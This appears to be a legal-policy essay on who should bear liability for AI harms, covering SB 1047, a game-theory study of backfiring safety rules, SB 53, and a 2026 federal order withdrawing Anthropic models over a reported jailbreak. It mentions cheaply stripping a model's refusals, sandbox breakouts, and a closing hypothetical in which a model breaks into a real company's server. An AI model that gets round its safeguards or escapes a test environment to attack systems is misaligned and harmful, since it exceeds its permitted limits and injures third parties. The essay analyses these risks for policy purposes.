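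Opponents answered that a model is a general-purpose tool. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared it to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the applications. A model uses the same ability to write a phishing email and ordinary marketing copy, and only the user knows which one he wants. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers can't see what people do with the copies. Under SB 1047's final text, the original developer of a covered model would have had a duty of care over any version that someone else spent less than $10 million modifying. Someone could have removed a model's refusals for $1,400, and a court would then have had to decide whether the developer should have made them harder to remove.

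Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

The opponents are right that the user is the primary wrongdoer in deliberate misuse. But SB 1047 required reasonable care, so a developer that took such care would not have been liable for a criminal who got around its safeguards. The better objection is that nobody knew what counted as reasonable care. Curl and Rozenshtein say it is extremely difficult to define "safe enough", and that developers might tune models to pass the required tests without making them safer. FOSTA showed how companies react when a law carries a heavy penalty but is unclear about what triggers it.

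Making only the user liable also has a problem, because few users could pay for $500 million of damage and some would be anonymous or abroad. Even a developer might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, so Curl and Rozenshtein mention compulsory insurance or an industry fund, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents.

### When a rule on one company changes another's effort

Another company often stands between the developer and the user and adapts the model for a particular purpose, such as medical screening. People who want to regulate applications would put the duty on that company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to work out how this would affect safety. Their game has five steps:

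1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the downstream firm or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and pays for whatever safety it adds.
4. The downstream firm adapts the model. It can add safety but can't take any away.
5. The product goes on sale and earns more if it is safer. If either company has walked away, both get nothing.

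In the simplest version, the cost to each company is the square of the safety it adds, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. Suppose each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and the companies share it equally. If the developer adds *d* and the final level is *s*, the developer's profit is *s*/2 − *d*² and the firm's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *d*)². With no rule, each company adds 0.25, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The table shows how different rules change the result:

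| Rule | Developer adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Firm must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, firm 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

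In the second row, a rule backfires. The minimum of 0.49 is lower than the level the companies would have reached without it, but it assures the developer that the firm will reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing. The developer therefore adds no safety and still collects half the revenue. The firm accepts this because it still earns a tiny profit and would otherwise earn none.

The loss of safety in that row is trivial, but it grows when the developer keeps more of the revenue. If the developer's share were 90 percent, a minimum of 0.30 for the firm would cut final safety from 0.50 to 0.30. A frontier developer with few rivals might be able to demand that share. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak rule on the firm alone will backfire.

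A rule on the firm can't backfire if it demands more than the companies would have done voluntarily. A minimum of 1.00 for the firm makes the product as safe as the joint rule does, but the developer does less than a third of the work and the firm earns nothing. A rule on the developer alone doubles the developer's effort and leaves the firm's unchanged. When the rule binds both, each company earns more than with no rule. They can't reach this result without a rule because, once the developer has done its part, the firm gains by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

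A set of 49,686 simulated games let companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules still backfired when they were weak and fell mostly on the downstream company.

The model assumes that customers pay for safety and that everybody complies with the rules, and it doesn't include criminals. Customers may pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead them but not for one that refuses to help attack strangers. If so, both companies would start from a lower level of effort. The model gives a good reason not to put the whole duty on the company nearest the harm, but it doesn't show how much safety a legislature should require.

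### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 used the wrong trigger, because the computing power used in training is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. But they don't want to regulate uses of AI instead. They point to HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that influenced important decisions about consumers. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advert.

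They would regulate the large companies that build frontier models. Their illustrative wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for broadly capable AI. They take no position on what the covered companies should have to do. The requirements could range from publishing test results to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, which he has since left.

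One advantage of regulating AI developers as companies is that many risks don't belong to any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, none large enough to trigger a rule by itself. American law often regulates banks as companies for a similar reason. A lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it ships.

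The trigger also affects whether developers want to know what their models can do. If a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, a developer could avoid it by not looking for them, much as the firms Arlen describes could avoid liability by not investigating their employees. If the law instead applied to companies based on their spending, a company would stay covered whatever its tests found.

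A developer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous abilities that spread to smaller developers. The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Its whole research budget was certainly larger, but a $1 billion threshold could easily miss a company like that, and American officials would struggle to reach it anyway.

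A spending trigger therefore selects companies that are easy to find. That choice is sound for dangers inside the company, such as theft or sabotage, because the company is the responsible actor. The case for it is weaker for misuse, because a criminal refused by a large developer may be able to download a similar model from a small one.

Having few companies to watch also makes enforcement easier. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest asking whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, skills and money to enforce the rule, and whether the penalty is enough to deter. They add that the chance of getting caught deters people far more than the size of the penalty. An agency can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for testing, but finding out whether the developer's staff follow its published safety policy takes audits or whistleblowers.

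### Whom the laws bind now

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers more companies than either state law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Much the same large developers | Anyone supplying a general-purpose model in the EU, plus suppliers and users of high-risk systems |
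| Main duties on frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model, with extra duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

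SB 53 combines a model-based trigger with a revenue test, which is close to one of the hybrids that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss. It also drops SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against critical harms. The state can penalise a developer for hiding an incident or breaking its own published framework, but SB 53 gives the state no claim against the developer for damage that a user does with the model. This answers the fairness objection, since the developer is penalised only for its own conduct. But a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising little in its framework, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company that earns more than $500 million a year.

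Neither state law puts duties on the company that adapts a model or on the person who uses it. The EU Act binds both developers and the businesses that use high-risk systems, which is closer to what Laufer and colleagues recommend. For now it mainly binds developers. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the rules on high-risk uses until at least December 2027.

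Transparency rules have wide support among people who agree on little else. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Ng, who called the risk of human extinction from AI "sensationalist", also urged Congress to require transparency.

### The order to withdraw two models

The federal government had no comparable statute when it decided in June 2026 that a model on the market was dangerous. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. As Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* explains, the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models the framework covered. Developers would give the government access to those models for 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement.

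On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

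The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

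Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added that no developer could yet stop every jailbreak, and that many users already found Fable's safeguards too broad. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions two other explanations for the order that were circulating. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without permission. The other was that the order continued the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

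On June 26 the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### Did the tool fit?

Anthropic was a sensible target because only it could repair Fable's safeguards or switch the model off. It did so the same day. If the government really believed that the public could use Fable as a cyber weapon, going to the developer was much better than looking for each person who might misuse it.

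Export control was a poor way to deal with a jailbreak, which works as well for an American as for a foreigner. If Anthropic had been able to follow the nationality-based order exactly, domestic criminals would still have had access. The order also shut out foreign staff whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem, and allies who were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dean Ball called the move "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

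Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export rules most clearly cover a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model online, so controlling them would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees. The rules might also cover particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But they haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers.

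The evidence suggests that officials chose export control mainly because it was available. The department can impose a licence requirement by letter, immediately and without public consultation, and had already done so for chips. Congress hadn't given any agency a clear power to recall a model. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were their main concern. They also extended a chokepoint from chips to a different problem without showing publicly that it suited the new one, which is one of the signs of drift. Still, an official who sincerely feared an imminent attack might have used the same power because nothing else would have worked that evening.

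Users also had an alternative. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the release isn't itself displacement. But nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2 with a letter, because anyone can download it and keep a copy. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) notes that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

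The order also affected other developers. OpenAI had planned to open its new GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when companies have just seen what happens to one that refuses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the executive order as licensing in practice, so it isn't only the administration's opponents on the left who hold this view.

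The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. That October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but objects to using that power without published rules, mandatory disclosure or court review. Because OpenAI agreed to the government's request, there was no order for a judge to review.

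Before the June 12 letter, Just Security predicted that leading developers might like this arrangement, because companies with access to the White House could help decide who gets advanced models and keep smaller rivals out. The treatment of Anthropic complicates that prediction, since being a leading developer didn't protect it. Anthropic also said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

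### Harm with no malicious user

The argument that the law should pursue the misuser does not apply when a model does harm that nobody intended. The Center for American Progress lists "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents" among the risks that Congress should address. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, link the case for independent oversight to sandbox breakouts, in which a model escapes a closed test environment.

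Suppose an outside tester tells a model that it is in a simulation and asks it to break into a company's network. The tester has switched off the model's safeguards and, by mistake, left it connected to the internet. The model finds a real company's server and breaks into it.

The tester could have prevented the intrusion most easily, by checking the internet connection. Only the developer could correct the model's readiness to attack. Neither is an intermediary in the way Lingo was, because there was no wrongdoing by a customer for them to stop. Nobody intended to harm the company, so any claim would probably rest on negligence. The company would have to show that it had suffered a loss and that the tester or developer had been careless.

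Curl and Rozenshtein explain that a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents a defendant from escaping such a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law doesn't divide responsibility between a developer and a tester who switched the safeguards off.

SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report a break-in like this one. Its definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but breaking into a stranger's server doesn't fit that description. An entity-based law could require developers to secure their tests and report any escape, whether or not anyone was hurt. But a law triggered by spending on AI development would not cover an outside tester that builds no models.
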